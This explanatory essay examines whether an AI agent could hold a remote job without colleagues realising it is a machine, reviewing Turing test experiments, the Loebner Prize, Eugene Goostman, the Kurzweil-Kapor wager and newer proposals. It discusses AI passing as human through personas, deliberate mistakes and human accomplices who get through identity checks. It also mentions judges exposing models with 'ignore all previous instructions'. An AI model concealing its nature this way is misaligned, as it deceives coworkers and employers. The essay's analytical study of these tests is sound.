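# Can an AI Pass as a Human Colleague? The Turing Test in Remote Work

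## What it means for an AI to pass as a human colleague

In the Turing test, a judge converses with hidden parties and tries to tell machine from human. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the test in 1950 and called it the imitation game. He let the judge communicate only in writing, so that looks and voice would not reveal who was human. Many office jobs are now done under similar conditions, and people who work from home may spend years with colleagues they have never met in person. This raises a practical form of Turing's question, which is whether an AI system could hold such a job without anyone on the team finding out.

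Suppose a company hires an analyst to work from home. The rest of the team know the analyst through chat messages, a weekly video call, and spreadsheets and reports in a shared folder. If the analyst is an AI agent (a language model that can operate a computer and act over many steps), several things could reveal that to the team. Its face on the call could lag behind its voice, or it could reply as fast at 3 a.m. as at noon. It could contradict in June what it said about a holiday in March, or someone in finance could find errors in its figures. Payroll and identity checks would stop many such schemes before the agent started work, though a human accomplice might get through those checks on its behalf.

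The team would also have innocent explanations for much of what they did notice. A frozen face would suggest a bad connection, and stilted prose may come from a real person who drafts emails with a chatbot, as many people now do. The AI passes as long as the team has a likelier explanation for each odd moment than that their colleague is a machine.

Saying that an AI "passes" may mean only that it fools a stranger for a few minutes. A much stronger claim is that it fools a suspicious expert for hours, and a stronger one still is that it works among colleagues for months undetected. Most published experiments test the weakest of these claims.

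### One hidden party or two

In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) went back to Turing's 1950 paper for the rules of his three-player game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with two contestants at once. One contestant tries to cause a wrong identification, and the other tries to help the interrogator get it right. Turing first described a man pretending to be a woman. He then replaced the man with a machine and judged it by whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In 1952 he sketched a looser version in which a jury questions a single hidden contestant and decides whether it is a human or a computer.

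Researchers still use both two-party and three-party tests. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one hidden party and says whether it is human or machine. The pass rate is the share of conversations in which judges call the machine human. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a human and a machine at the same time and picks which one is human. The win rate is the share of trials in which the judge picks the machine. Random guessing would give an expected win rate of 50%.

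A pass rate can only be interpreted against a human baseline, because any machine would score 100% with judges who call everybody human and 0% with judges who call nobody human. The baseline is how often judges call real people human under the same conditions, and it can be surprisingly low. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), an early two-party experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges called real people human only 66% of the time. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken dialogue, the figure was 86.7% for English and 70.0% for Chinese.

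Whether an AI passes as human can depend on the baseline it is compared with. In a 2024 follow-up experiment, which Temtsin and colleagues summarise, judges took the language model GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations. That is above 50%, but 13 percentage points below the 67% rate at which the same judges took real people for human.

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, argue that the three-party design is harder for the machine because the judge can compare it directly with a real person, rather than with an idea of one, and knows that exactly one of the two is human. On their reading, a good score in a two-party test shows that people easily mistake the machine for a human, while a score of 50% in a three-party test shows that they cannot tell the two apart. A workplace looks more like the two-party test, since the team has no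 second analyst whom they know to be human if the first is not. The team is also at a disadvantage compared with a two-party judge, who at least knows to ask whether the other party is human.

There is also no agreed pass mark. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) notes that later writers often count a machine as passing if no more than about 67% to 70% of judges identify it, a figure similar to one in a forecast Turing made. Temtsin and colleagues, following the philosopher Jack Copeland, object that Turing was making a prediction, not setting a standard. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* also treats any result in which judges score below 50% as a sign that the experimenters made a mistake. That seems too strong because, as Jones and Bergen point out, judges compare each party with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine may fit their idea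 of a person better than some real people do.

The phrase "virtual Turing test" has no settled meaning either. Barberi's *The Ultimate Turing Test*, a 1992 essay for a Syracuse University philosophy class, used it for a meeting in virtual reality, where the judge could watch the other party's gestures and gaze and ask it to pour the tea. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet*, by Neumann and two co-authors (2009), proposed running versions of the test in the online world Second Life. According to *Una compañía dice haber creado un modelo IA*, on the Spanish technology site Xataka, even video has no single recognised protocol, and a 2023 paper had already used "Video Turing Test" for a check on how well an AI understands videos. Here a virtual Turing test means a test of whether people take an AI for a human when they meet it only through the chat, calls and shared files of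 remote work.

### Why a pass is hard to prove

A machine passes a three-party test when judges cannot tell it from a person, so the experimenter has to show that there is no difference. This is difficult because an experiment that finds no difference may have had too few trials to detect one.

Suppose judges pick the machine in 45 of 100 trials. The usual margin of error for a share is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of trials. Here the margin is just under 10 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 55%. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments. The machine passes because the interval includes 50%, the rate expected by chance. If judges instead pick the machine in 450 of 1,000 trials, the margin shrinks to about 3 points and the interval runs from about 42% to 48%, so the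 machine fails with the same win rate.

Small experiments therefore favour the machine. In the study by Jones and Bergen, Meta's model LLaMa-3.1 won 49 of 108 games against undergraduates, or 45.4%, which they counted as not significantly below chance. The formula above gives an interval of roughly 36% to 55%, which is consistent both with judges who were guessing and with judges who spotted the machine nearly two times in three.

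Temtsin and colleagues rely on an even weaker null result. They ran Turing's original game, with a man imitating a woman, and 16 of 37 interrogators (43%) answered correctly. They found no significant difference from 50% and suggested that later experimenters could use 50% as the benchmark instead of running the human game. With 37 trials, though, the confidence interval runs from about 27% to 59%, which is weak grounds for dropping Turing's own benchmark.

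Large experiments can mislead in the other direction. If judges mistake the machine for the human 45% of the time, they are right 55% of the time. With enough trials, that is statistically better than chance, but it would barely help a manager who doubts that a particular employee is human.

One remedy is to fix in advance how big a difference would matter, say five points either side of 50%, and to claim a pass only if the whole confidence interval falls inside that band. Even if judges split exactly evenly, this takes about 385 trials. The other remedy is to look for a win rate above 50%, which doesn't rely on failing to find a difference. Jones and Bergen found one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which judges picked over the real person 73% of the time. Such a machine is still distinguishable from people, but the judges tend to get wrong which is which.

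A score of 50% could also mean that the judges weren't trying, since bored participants who click at random will give any machine that score. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* criticises a large public online test for having no baseline, and so no way to rule out inattentive players. That study included a weak control, ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s so crude that attentive judges should catch it. In the Jones and Bergen three-party games, judges picked ELIZA over the human only 23% of the time, so most of them were paying attention and the set-up could reveal a difference. If ELIZA had also scored near 50%, the newer models' scores would have meant nothing. But judges who can catch a program from the 1960s may still miss differences that better judges, or the same judges with more time, would find.

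### From a short chat to a job

Time is the clearest difference between the experiments and the analyst's job. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* criticizes one large online test because its conversations lasted two minutes and each participant sent only four or five messages. Jones and Bergen allowed five minutes and later repeated the experiment with fifteen, and the best models still passed. Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit. Their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to decide, and 36 of the 37 identified the machine, an older model called GPT-4-Turbo. Neither team found a significant overall link between conversation length and the judge's accuracy.

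That finding covers minutes and can't safely be extended to months, because every working day gives the machine another chance to slip. If it has a 1% chance each day of doing something no colleague can explain away, it has about a 55% chance of lasting 60 working days and about an 8% chance of lasting 250. The 1% is invented, and real slips would not be independent, but a risk too small to show up in a fifteen-minute chat could easily expose the machine within a year.

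People are usually less suspicious at work than in a laboratory, since they do not join meetings to work out who is human. The American start-up Tavus, which makes avatars with synthetic faces and voices for live calls, told participants in its own trial that they would be talking to another human. After one minute, 26 of 54 took the avatar for a person, according to Mediasat's *Tavus says its Griffin AI passed a Turing test over video* (2026), and more than half said they had never considered that it might be an AI. Xataka adds that participants were asked "human or AI?" only at the end. In an adversarial test, by contrast, judges try hard to expose the machine, and the human participants try hard to prove that they are human. In the experiments by Jones and Bergen, judges were most often right when they typed nonsense or gave commands such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few people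 would try that on a new colleague, but anyone who does become suspicious has weeks in which to try it.

How much the judges know about AI may also matter, but the evidence on this is poor. Turing said in 1952 that his questioners should not be experts on machines, so Temtsin and colleagues kept people from computer science and philosophy departments out of the game with the machine. Jones and Bergen found that judges who reported knowing more about language models did no better than the rest, but they did not specifically recruit experts and say this still needs to be done. In a software company, many of the judges would know how current systems work and where they fail.

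How easily an AI passes may also depend on the channel. A video call reveals the timing of speech and the movement of a face, which typed messages hide. The human baselines quoted earlier were 66% in text and 87% in spoken English. They come from separate experiments, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people may recognise one another more easily by voice, which would give the machine a higher standard to match. Video adds a complication because a synthetic face may have a real person behind it. *React to This (RTT)* (2025) proposes a test for roughly this situation, in which a judge spends one minute with an embodied agent and then says whether a human was operating it remotely.

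A colleague must also stay consistent over time. Each conversation in the experiments started afresh, but the analyst's team can search the chat history for what the analyst wrote in March. The team also shares far more knowledge, about clients, old quarrels and who is on leave, than a five-minute chat can draw on. LLaMa-3.1 won 65% of its games among paid participants recruited online through Prolific, but only 45% among undergraduates. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students may have been better judges because they could ask each other about campus lunch spots and the latest slang.

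Colleagues talk to each other, unlike participants in an experiment. Jones and Bergen had each judge decide alone and gave no feedback between rounds. On a team, one person may notice that the analyst gave two people different accounts of the same weekend, and another may notice that the analyst has never been ill. Neither observation means much alone, but colleagues can combine them. Turing's 1952 jury comes closest to this, though it meets for only one session, while a team meets every week.

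Finally, a chat test produces only a verdict, while the analyst produces reports that other people check against the accounts, build on and later ask questions about.

### Passing and being good at the job

An AI can do bad work without being recognized as an AI. A team that finds wrong figures in the analyst's reports will probably conclude that they have hired a poor analyst. People can mistake a system for a human even when it is incapable of the simplest office task. In the Jones and Bergen study, judges decided in 31 of 133 games that ELIZA was the human and the actual person was the machine. Some explained that ELIZA was sarcastic, or that an AI would not be so rude.

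A model can also pass more often without becoming more capable. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with a persona prompt, which told it to adopt the character and writing style of an introverted young person who uses slang. With a minimal prompt that told it only to convince the judge and supplied some background facts, it won 36%. The model had the same knowledge and skill in both conditions, so an employer who wanted the work done would have had no reason to prefer the version that passed.

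The Turing-AGI Test, which Andrew Ng proposes in *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, measures only competence. A judge designs several days of remote work for a computer or a skilled professional, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking real calls, with feedback along the way. The computer passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human, even if it discloses that it is a machine.

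Philosophers have a related worry about intelligence itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary entity that uses words just as people do but has no intelligence. The team could leave open whether the analyst has a mind, but they would want to know whether the reports are right and who, or what, is writing them.

To pass as a colleague, an AI has to do the work and appear human, and these goals can conflict. In the Jones and Bergen games, judges who picked a party as the human because it lacked some piece of knowledge were right more often than most. The researchers also delayed each machine message according to its length, since people need time to read and type. An agent in the analyst's job would face the same problem with whole reports. If a report that should take a week arrives in ten minutes, somebody will ask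 how it was done, even if the work is excellent.

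## From Turing's prediction to a two-hour wager, 1950 to 2014

### What Turing predicted

The conflict between doing a task well and seeming human goes back to the paper that introduced the game. In a sample exchange in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), an interrogator asks a hidden party to add 34957 and 70764. After about 30 seconds the party answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error there, but he later considers the objection that an interrogator could catch a machine by its perfect arithmetic. He replies that a machine built for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes". Those mistakes would help the machine pass as human, but a finance department would not keep an analyst who made them on purpose.

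Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time", around the year 2000, programmers could make computers play the imitation game so well that "an average interrogator will not have more than ..." chance of naming the right party after "five minutes of questioning". The computers would need a storage capacity of about 10⁹. Turing measured capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, so the unit is a bit. His figure is therefore about 125 megabytes, roughly 6,000 times the capacity of the computer then running at Manchester.

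The prediction means that the machine would win at least 30% of three-party tests, well short of the 50% expected from a perfect imitation. Interrogators who spotted the machine with certainty in four games out of ten, and guessed in the other six, would be right 70% of the time (40% plus half of 60%). Since the figure is for an average interrogator, a machine could meet it even if experts caught it every time. By the end of 2000, no program had reached this win rate in an unrestricted game.

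Turing kept looks and voices out of the game because he saw little point in dressing up a thinking machine in artificial flesh. The players may also brag about their strength or charm as much as they like, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". Colleagues can ask for demonstrations, and they see one whenever they open an analyst's spreadsheet.

Turing came closer to working life when he discussed the viva voce, an oral exam that tests whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it by rote. He described it as the same game without the third player. In his example, the examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the writer answers that it wouldn't scan. A manager who asks an analyst why last month's forecast was so high is giving a similar test, and may do so every week.

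### The Loebner Prize

The game first became a regular public contest when Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, funded a yearly prize. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist and one of the referees, wrote the fullest account of the day, *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

The prize committee spent almost two years planning and realised early that no program had any chance in Turing's original game. It therefore let each contestant choose a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". The committee recruited ten judges through a newspaper job advertisement and planned for them to talk with six programs and four people. Rented computers failed on the day, so only two of the people took part. The organisers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes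 to about seven to meet the press's deadlines. Each judge then ranked the eight participants from least to most human and drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people.

On average the judges ranked both people above every program, but five of the ten judged the winning program, Joseph Weintraub's, to be human. Three took Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a machine, at least one of them reasoning that no human would know so much about him. The judges knew that at least two of the parties were human. Because of the missing people, only two were, so a judge who mistook a person for a machine also had to mistake a machine for a person. Shieber thought this might account for one or two of the errors.

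Weintraub's program often repeated the judges' own words back to them with the pronouns changed, as ELIZA had done in the 1960s. Its topic, "whimsical conversation", protected it, because a non sequitur that would be a failure in a discussion of burgundy is acceptable as whimsy. Shieber traced the trick to PARRY, a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling its transcripts from those of real patients, because they expected such patients to give evasive and irrelevant answers. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, mocked the result by announcing a model of an autistic patient that never replied and so needed only a typewriter with no computer attached.

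After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. When Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this, Weintraub suggested repeating a question several times, which the rules also forbade. More than thirty years later, typing nonsense was one of the judges' most effective tactics in the Jones and Bergen games.

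Shieber's wider objection was to the contest's incentives. He argued that a prize helps when the goal is just beyond current technology, as human-powered flight was in 1959, when Henry Kremer offered a prize that a team won in 1977. If someone in 1492 had offered a yearly prize for the highest human-powered flight, he suggested, a man with springs on his shoes would have won, and the next year's entrants would have built bigger springs, because nobody could invent the airfoil in a year. He thought AI was in a similar state in the early 1990s, so a yearly contest would reward tricks such as random typing errors without advancing the science. The second contest, in 1992, had three programs, down from six, and Weintraub won again, this time with "men vs. women" as the official topic.

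Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, was ruder. According to Salon (2003), he called the prize "obnoxious and stupid" and offered cash to anyone who could persuade Loebner to abolish it. Loebner joked that this made Minsky a co-sponsor. He answered Shieber more seriously in *Why a Loebner Prize*, explaining that his main purpose was to develop the test itself, which scientists and philosophers had discussed for decades without taking any steps to run it. This is a fair defence. In the 1991 contest, judges took a human player for a machine because the player knew too much, and the scoring rule went wrong when two people dropped out. Both problems would have been hard to foresee without running the test.

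Later contests were stricter. From 1995 judges could ask about anything, and *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize* (Powers, 1998) describes a panel on which half the judges were AI experts. The $2,000 bronze medal went to the best program each year, regardless of quality. The $25,000 silver was for passing the Turing test in text, which meant fooling half the judges, according to the International Herald Tribune (2001). Only programs that had done so could try for the $100,000 gold, which also required them to look and sound like a person. Loebner had not defined this audio-visual requirement. Powers suggested a version of show and tell in which the organisers hand each contestant an object and ask it to discuss the object's purpose.

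No program ever won the silver or the gold, and the last contest took place in 2019. The University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) reports that in the 2011 contest, each of four judges, one of them a professor of AI, compared each of four programs with a person, and no program fooled any of them. Four school pupils, who had only ten minutes per round, also caught the machine every time.

### Eugene Goostman

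Eugene Goostman, a program by Vladimir Veselov, Eugene Demchenko and Sergey Ulasen, missed the 2011 final. Twelve staff and students at Exeter chose the finalists by reading each program's answers to 20 set questions, such as whether an ant or an anteater is larger, and voting for the four most human-like answers to each question. Goostman came eighth of nine with 6.95% of the votes, compared with the 11% it would have received in an even split.

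The program did much better in live conversation. At a 2012 contest at Bletchley Park, held in the centenary year of Turing's birth, it fooled judges 29% of the time. At a 2014 contest organised by the University of Reading, it fooled judges 33% of the time in five-minute conversations, the Daily Dot reported. The university announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. The university had used a pass mark of 30%, which it got by subtracting the 70% in Turing's forecast from 100%.

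The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine who spoke English as a second language. Judges would not expect him to know much about the world, and they could attribute odd grammar or an answer that missed the point to his English. If he changed the subject abruptly, he might just be bored. Most judges would also have had little idea how a real Ukrainian boy would write in English, so they had nothing definite to compare the answers with. This was a milder form of PARRY's trick, and it had already worked in 1991, when a program posing as a seven-year-old fooled one judge.

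The 13-year-old persona was less help with the set questions at Exeter, because the voters did not know which program had written which answer, and a 13-year-old should know that an anteater is bigger than an ant.

The 2014 result is also statistically weak. With 30 judges, 33% is ten people, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 50%. The result therefore does not show that the true rate was above 30%, or that the program had improved since 2012.

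The persona of a 13-year-old would not work in an office, but an adult version is easy to imagine. A recruit who has just changed industries and works in a second language has an excuse for many kinds of mistakes in the first few months. After that, the team would expect the recruit to have learned the job.

### Tests of more than conversation

While the Loebner contests were rewarding small talk, other researchers proposed harder tests. To pass the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's Total Turing Test, a machine would have to do everything a person can do, with objects as well as words, so it would in effect have to be a robot. It would also have to behave so that nobody could tell it was a machine.

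Harnad's reason was what he called the symbol grounding problem. A computer that only relates words to other words is like someone trying to learn a first language from a dictionary, with nothing to connect the words to the world. He concluded that a machine without senses and movement could not pass even the written test if it was unrestricted. Powers predicted that if Harnad was right, the first program to pass the written test should also be able to pass the total test, and that if he was wrong, the two tests would probably be passed some years apart.

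Language models have since passed five- and fifteen-minute written tests without robot bodies. These short passes don't settle whether Harnad was wrong, because the written test he had in mind was more like correspondence with a lifelong pen pal. The pen pal is also a better model than the robot for the remote analyst, whose job involves years of correspondence and no physical work.

In 2003, Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems (programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules), instead narrowed the test to one professional field, such as molecular biology. The judge, a leading scientist in the field, questions two hidden parties, a computer and a scientist of similar standing. The judge sets them problems and asks for explanations and theories, much as one would with a colleague. The computer passes if the judge does no better than chance at telling them apart.

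Goostman's strategy would fail at once in this test, because ignorance would give the machine away. The drawback is that every trial takes up the time of two eminent scientists. The test also covers only the professional side of working life, so a judge who asks only about proteins will never hear the machine contradict itself about a holiday.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed an employment test that measures progress towards human-level AI by the share of ordinary jobs that machines can do acceptably. He wanted researchers to build general systems that could learn new jobs through education and training, as people do, rather than a separate program for each job. A machine could do well on the test while openly identified as a machine, since no judge has to mistake it for a person. The same is true of Andrew Ng's more recent proposal. Nilsson's test comes closest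 to measuring what an employer wants to know, but it isn't designed to measure whether colleagues would notice that they were working with a machine.

The BotPrize, which Philip Hingston of Edith Cowan University in Australia started in 2008, removed most of the talk and all of the useful work from the Turing test. Judges played the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004* against a mixture of people and programs, and tried to tell them apart by how they moved, aimed and fought. Perfect aim gives a program away, so the better entrants made their bots less accurate and had them copy the movements of human players. In 2012 the judges took two of the bots for human about 52% of the time, but real people only about 40% of the time.

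The bots barely reached the 50% pass mark but comfortably beat the human baseline, which suggests that the judges had the wrong idea of how people play. An office team can also judge the analyst by behaviour, including when the analyst comes online, how quickly a cursor moves through a shared spreadsheet, and whether the analyst ever opens the wrong file.

### The Kurzweil-Kapor wager

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, who had founded the software company Lotus, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his predictions about technology, bet on a written test far longer than any of these contests. Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The terms appear in Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), *Bet 1*, on Long Bets, a website for public wagers run by the Long Now Foundation. If Kapor wins, the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation,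 a digital rights group he co-founded, and if he loses, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation.

KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the full rules. A committee of three runs the test: Kurzweil or his nominee, Kapor or his nominee, and a third member whom the other two choose to represent the middle ground. The committee appoints three judges and three human participants, or "foils", whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the foils by text message for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all. The computer and the foils all try to seem as human as possible and may invent their life stories. The foils must not have had their intelligence enhanced by machines, even external ones, so they could not get help from a chatbot.

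To pass, the computer has to meet both of these conditions by the end of 2029:

- At least two of the three judges say that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four parties from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three foils.

The ranking makes the test considerably harder. Suppose all three judges say the computer is human, but two of them rank it last. Its median rank is then 1, the lowest possible. At most one judge can have ranked a foil last, so every foil has a higher median and the computer fails.

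Even a perfect imitation could fail on the ranking. If the judges could not tell the computer from the foils, it would, like any of the foils, finish in the top two of four about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count in its favour. The rules call for at least three trials in each session, which should help a good machine, but they don't specify how many it has to pass.

Each interview lasts two hours, 24 times as long as the conversations in Turing's prediction. The computer has to fool two out of three judges, whereas Turing predicted that it would fool about three interrogators in ten. The committee can also choose judges who know how such systems work. The wager is still much easier than the analyst's job in other respects, because an interview is shorter than a morning's work and no judge has to rely on what the computer produces.

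Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance test, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both depend on recalling facts. In the Turing test, though, a judge may ask about anything in human life. People have bodies, senses and feelings, and Kapor held that memory and identity grow out of physical experience. A computer has none of this, so he thought it would be unable to fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it".

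Kapor also doubted that a machine could learn what it needed by reading scanned books and other printed matter, as Kurzweil planned. He replied that people learn mainly from experience and that much of what they learn is tacit, meaning that they cannot put it into words. If nobody has written this knowledge down, it will not be in the books. He added that AI researchers had long promised too much, citing the expert systems of the 1980s. Investors had put large sums into start-ups that promised such programs would match human experts, and the companies then failed.

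Kurzweil argued from exponential trends. He expected computing power to grow until machines matched the brain, and brain scanning to improve until engineers could work out how each region processes information and copy its methods in software. He usually estimated the hardware needed at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection. In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (Kurzweil, 2002), he complains of how little he can read and take in with his "mere hundred trillion connections". He saw the human brain as a limit that machines would overtake. Kapor thought Kurzweil was assuming what he had to show, because nobody knew whether thought was only information processing, and people had once compared the brain to a telephone switchboard with similar confidence.

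The main question is how much of human experience a machine can learn from text. Kapor's point about tacit knowledge is weaker than it looks, because the human foils can also communicate only through text. If people cannot put certain knowledge into words, a foil cannot use it to prove that he is human. Kapor needs knowledge that people can express when a judge asks but have rarely written down, such as how a wet wool coat feels on a crowded bus. A machine would have to infer this from what people have written about coats, rain and buses. That might be possible, and it is easier because the rules let the machine invent the rest of its life.

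Kurzweil's proposed route also proved only partly right. Modern language models learned from enormous amounts of text, as he hoped, but their designers did not build them by scanning the brain region by region.

Kurzweil did not try to collect his winnings after the announcement about Goostman. Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reported that he did not count it as a win. He posted a transcript of a conversation with the program and expected a long period of similarly dubious claims, according to Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). The bet remains open. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, in response to a question posted by Barnett (2020).

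## Tests redesigned for long conversations and remote work, 2020 to 2026

Forecasters need an event that people will agree has happened. The dispute over Eugene Goostman had shown that "a computer passes the Turing test" was not such an event. Fluent language models made agreement harder, because they could handle the small talk that Goostman could only dodge. From 2020 onwards, forecasters and AI researchers proposed several harder tests. Some still conceal which participant is the machine, but use longer conversations and better judges. Others mostly drop the concealment and test whether the machine can do a job.

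### What a short chat leaves out

In *Beyond the Turing Test* (2023), the software engineer Steve Newman argued that language models did best on questions that need little background. His example of a harder question was how a company should change its product plan after a competitor's announcement the day before. An employee could answer from knowledge of the product, the customers and past arguments about price. The question wouldn't help a judge tell a person from a model in a five-minute chat, because a human player who had never heard of the company couldn't answer it either.

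Giving the background to both the model and the human player does not solve this, because a current model can read a year of planning documents in minutes and a person would need days. A test that includes the background therefore has to last long enough for the person to learn it.

Stricter test conditions may help judges recognise a model even within a few minutes. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, by three researchers at Ariel University in Israel, compares two tests of the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, with paid online workers. In the simple test, each judge chatted with one hidden party for two minutes and earned a flat 50 cents. The enhanced test had three parties and lasted five minutes. Participants first had to pass a short quiz, and the judge and the human player each earned another 50 cents if the judge answered correctly. When the model had a persona prompt, 18 of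 41 judges (44%) recognised it in the simple test and 22 of 31 (71%) in the enhanced one. Without the prompt, the shares were 68% and 93%.

The published test statistics don't quite match the published counts, but both differences remain significant at the 5% level when recalculated. Their meaning is less clear. The hidden party in the simple test was always the AI, so a judge could have scored 100% by calling everyone a machine, a strategy that doesn't help in a three-party test. The researchers also changed the time, pay, quiz and number of parties at once, so their results cannot show which change mattered. The model, with about a billion parameters, was also tiny for 2025. Much larger models passed the five-minute three-party test that Jones and Bergen ran.

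The same researchers also proposed a much more demanding test, which they called the Ultimate Turing Test, apparently unaware that Barberi had used the name in 1992. The judges would have experience of detecting language models, and the human players would be experts in a field such as software engineering. Both parties could use the internet and even other AI systems, and the judge might ask them to place an online order, build a website or make a video. The researchers did not set a length or a pass mark for the test.

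### Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test

Matthew Barnett, who writes about and forecasts AI progress, supplied the missing details for conversation in a 2022 question on the prediction site Metaculus, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* He meant this definition to be clearer and more thorough than his earlier one.

Barnett defines a Turing test as any trial in which an AI is told to pretend to be human and judges are told to distinguish it from the human players, whom he calls confederates. The trial can take any format and use almost any medium that allows communication in natural language, so typed chat, phone calls and video would all qualify. A developer who wanted to pass would presumably choose typed chat, which needs no voice or face. The Tavus video trial would not qualify, because its participants did not know that they were judging anything.

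A test is "long" if the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours. The wording doesn't make clear whether each judge gets two hours. Four judges who took half an hour each would keep the AI talking for two hours, but each would have only a quarter of the time that a judge gets in the Kurzweil-Kapor wager.

A test is "informed" if every judge and every confederate has an expert-level understanding of contemporary AI and of how it fails. The confederates need this knowledge as much as the judges do because they have to prove that they are human, and an expert knows which answers look machine-made and what current systems do badly. Cynthia Clay, whom three judges took for a machine in 1991 when she talked about Shakespeare, might have done better if she had known what to avoid. Because the knowledge must be contemporary, the standard also rises over time, and someone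 who knew the weaknesses of models in 2022 would have to learn those of the latest ones.

The test must also be "adversarial", meaning that the judges and confederates must all try in good faith to make the AI fail, and they lose together if it passes. This rule addresses a problem seen in Human or Not?, an online game with over 1.5 million participants, where, according to *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, some people answered as they thought an AI would. Such players lower the human baseline, which makes the AI's results look better.

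When all the humans are on one side, they may be tempted to cheat. A judge and a confederate could agree on a password or mention something that happened at a conference they both attended. The Kurzweil-Kapor rules prevent this by excluding judges who know the human players. Barnett has no such rule and relies on Metaculus administrators to exclude tests with cheating, conflicts of interest or rogue participants.

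The pass mark is generous for a test with such strict conditions. The AI passes if at least 50% of judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the confederates. With five confederates, 20% is one person, so the AI can come fifth out of six in half of the judges' rankings and last in the rest, and still pass. An AI that imitated people perfectly would come last in only one ranking in six on average, so it would almost always pass if there were enough judges.

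A much worse imitation could also pass. Suppose a judge has a 40% chance of spotting the AI for certain and otherwise ranks the six parties at random. The AI then comes last 50% of the time (40% plus a sixth of the remaining 60%), which is just enough to pass. The test is much harder with a single confederate, because the AI has to beat that person in half of the judgments. The same AI would win only 30% of the time, half of the 60% in which the judge is guessing.

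The definition sets no minimum number of judges either. If this machine faced one confederate and four judges, it would pass if at least two judges were wrong, which has about a 35% chance of happening. With 20 judges, at least ten would have to be wrong, and the chance falls to about 5%. The question resolves on the first credible report of a pass, so a developer could keep trying. Over four separate trials with four judges each, the machine would have about an 82% chance of passing at least once. The main safeguard is that the administrators must consider the test well designed, and they would have good reason to reject one with four judges.

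### The two-hour test with images and audio

Another Metaculus question, from 2020, includes a two-hour Turing test among its conditions for the first general AI system. The participants can exchange text, images and audio files, as people do in a messaging app. The judges are told to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human players, and to unmask the computer. The same system must also assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems.

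Images and audio let a judge ask for the practical demonstrations that Turing ruled out. The judge might ask for a photograph of the other party's lunch beside a handwritten note, or for a voice message with a hummed tune. An AI could forge these files more easily than it could take part in a live call, since people don't expect a photograph or a voice message to arrive instantly. The test resembles the chat channel of a remote job more than its meetings.

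Barnett would accept two hours of plain text but requires expert judges. The older test requires pictures and sound, but its judges could be newcomers to AI who had just read their instructions. It also leaves the pass mark to Metaculus administrators, who would accept a single well-designed demonstration. An organiser could easily satisfy both by having experts exchange pictures and voice messages for two hours.

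A machine could pass even the combined two-hour test and still be unable to maintain a budget forecast for three months, because the judges would not see failures that take months to develop.

### Ng's test of several days at work

Andrew Ng's *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, published in January 2026, sets out the rules of his Turing-AGI Test. A judge assigns the candidate several days of remote work, and the candidate gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom, but no webcam.

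Without a webcam, the AI doesn't have to generate a convincing face, though it may still have to speak, as in Ng's call-centre example. Feedback during the test also lets the judge see whether the candidate learns from its mistakes. For example, if a supervisor corrects a trainee who quotes the wrong refund policy on Tuesday, the judge can check whether the trainee gets it right on Wednesday.

The candidate doesn't know in advance what the job will be. Ng objects that most AI benchmarks use a fixed set of questions, so developers end up tuning their models to it, at least indirectly. He likes that Turing let the judge ask about anything, and he extends that freedom from questions to jobs. He dislikes the emphasis on fooling people and repeats Shieber's complaint about fake typing errors in the Loebner Prize.

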